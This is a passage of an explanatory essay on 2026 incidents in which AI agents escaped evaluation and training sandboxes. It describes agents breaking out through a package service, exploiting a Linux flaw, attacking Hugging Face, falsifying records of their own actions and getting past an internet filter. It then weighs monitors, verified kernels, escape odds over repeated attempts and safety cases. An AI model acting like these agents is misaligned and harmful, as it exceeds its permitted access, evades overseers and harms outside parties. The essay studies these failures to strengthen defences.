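| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and connected its agents to the attack on July 20 |

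Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs before the attack. The June 27 alert, two weeks before the attack, correctly led staff to the evaluation, so the failure was in the response. By July 19 the alert was too late to help Hugging Face, which had already discovered the intrusion itself.

The safeguards also had gaps in what they covered. OpenAI's restrictions blocked direct connections to the internet but not the route through the package service. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents but not on the evaluations in question, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

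Agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and neither organization fully reconciles the two findings. Even if OpenAI is right, a monitor that relied on the falsified transcripts could have reached the wrong verdict.

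### Would better checks have stopped it?

OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors for the retrospective analysis, so their results on the same events may be too optimistic. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the June 27 alert.

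OpenAI also tested its automated reviewer, which checks commands that need extra permissions before they run, on several of the agents' records. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. A reviewer that can block an action before it runs doesn't depend on how quickly staff answer an alert, but it can still miss dangerous actions.

A verified kernel could have blocked part of the attack. At one stage, agents used a known flaw in Linux, an ordinary operating system, to gain control of a machine inside OpenAI. seL4's proofs rule out flaws like this in the verified parts of the kernel. But the proofs wouldn't have covered the package service that the agents escaped through.

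The other two incidents of 2026 were also failures of coverage. Anthropic disclosed in July that it had misconfigured some of its evaluations. A misconfiguration can undermine even a verified kernel, because the kernel enforces whatever permissions it is given. A proof that covers the settings helps only if the written description of them is correct.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the agent got through a gap in the restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Under rules OpenAI had adopted in August, a reasoning monitor should also have covered the run if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI responded much more strongly than it had in June, pausing the training of its most capable models.

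There is no evidence that an AI defeated a formal proof in any of these incidents. OpenAI attributes its July incident to flaws in ordinary software, and the other two involved a misconfiguration and a gap in a filter. This is encouraging for verified isolation, but the incidents didn't test it. AI systems have already helped people find bugs in Lean's kernel, so a developer shouldn't assume that verified software would be safe from a similar search.

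### What repetition does to small risks

If each attempt to get out has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

As with a world model that could fail at any step, reducing the chance of escape per attempt helps, but more attempts can cancel the improvement. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one escape is 9.5% over 100 attempts, but back to 63% over 1,000.

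Numbers like these are realistic, since METR says the July evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. If each agent's chance of escape also fell 100-fold, from 1% to 0.01%, an escape would be about as likely among 10,000 agents as it was among 100 before.

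The agents also kept trying when they couldn't solve a task. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason.

The July attempts weren't independent, because agents shared what they found. Once one agent had discovered a way out, the others only had to read about it. METR also found that agents did things together that they couldn't have done alone. The formula can therefore underestimate the risk when agents can communicate. It can also overestimate the risk, because even 10,000 attempts won't get through a barrier that has no flaw the agents could exploit.

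The main advantage of a proof is that, as long as its assumptions hold, no escape attempt can succeed, so repeated attempts don't help the AI. The remaining risk is that an assumption is false. If there is a 1% chance that somebody has set a permission wrongly, the risk from that mistake is at most 1%, however often the AI tries.

But this holds only while the system stays the same. If engineers change it 100 times, and each change has an independent 1% chance of opening a gap, the chance that at least one does is 63%. OpenAI warns in its technical report that establishing security guarantees once isn't enough, because its systems change quickly and several unrelated changes can combine to create a weakness. A verified container would need new proofs, or at least a new check of its assumptions, whenever someone changes something the proofs depend on.

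Repetition can also help the people guarding the AI, because every failed attempt gives them a chance to notice. Suppose a monitor detects 20% of failed attempts and the developer permanently stops the AI after the first alarm. On each attempt, the AI has a 1% chance of getting out, and there is a 0.99 × 0.2 = 19.8% chance that the developer stops it. The chance that it ever gets out is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.198) ≈ 4.8%,

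even if it could otherwise try forever. A monitor that misses four out of five failed attempts can thus greatly reduce the risk, provided somebody responds. If nobody does, the chance of escape over 100 attempts is still 63%. The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If it always misses the same kind of attempt, an AI that keeps using that kind will never set off the alarm.

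### Stopping the work

OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and, by July 25, had stopped all training and use of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also stopped research in which models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume.

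Besides extending its monitoring, OpenAI required high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions, so a flaw in one wouldn't be enough to let an agent out. It is also developing a way to end an evaluation automatically if alerted staff don't respond. That wouldn't have stopped the run on June 27, when staff responded and decided to let it continue.

OpenAI later dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. People acted on these results before customers received the model, which is easier than stopping an agent that is already working.

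### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI now writes them before major reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to make its models significantly more capable (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*).

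Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Moving the requirement from release to training makes sense because the July and September incidents happened before the models involved were publicly released.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work:

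1. The training team explains how it will keep the model aligned, contain it and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
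5. If OpenAI discovers something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, it starts a plan to pause all the affected training.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also recommends guarding against tampering by keeping records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can rewrite. This protects records once they are stored, but doesn't help if an agent can falsify them first.

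A rule like the one in step 5 could have changed what happened in July. In a safety case for the cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI would have had to explain why the agents couldn't take over the package service. On July 5, it learned that they had taken it over. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the evaluations two days later. The rule would have required it to reconsider the whole safety case. However, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, and the July attack happened during an evaluation.

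A safety case still rests mostly on judgement. It can include a proof about the container, but it must then also include evidence that the proof's assumptions hold in the actual system. Other claims, such as how well a monitor would catch an unfamiliar attack, depend on tests. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complicated behaviour as they become more capable.

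The people who approve the case also work for the company that wants to train the model. The dissenting report and individual vetoes make it harder for one enthusiastic team to push a run through, and the guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the argument. But a veto helps only if someone is willing to use it. thezvi thinks the full plan would greatly improve on current practice but isn't sure it would be enough.

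### Cutting the connection and slowing down

By November, OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the July incident showed why developers shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. An escape reveals a real weakness, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, because a later model may be better at finding a way out.

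Removing a model's internet connection is a stronger measure than filtering it, because a filter has to classify every request correctly. But models that work for customers often need the internet, so many of them can't stay disconnected after training. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let developers be cautious without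 falling behind. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It is also unclear how to measure when a model crosses one. OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

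Perplexity is easy to calculate, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.
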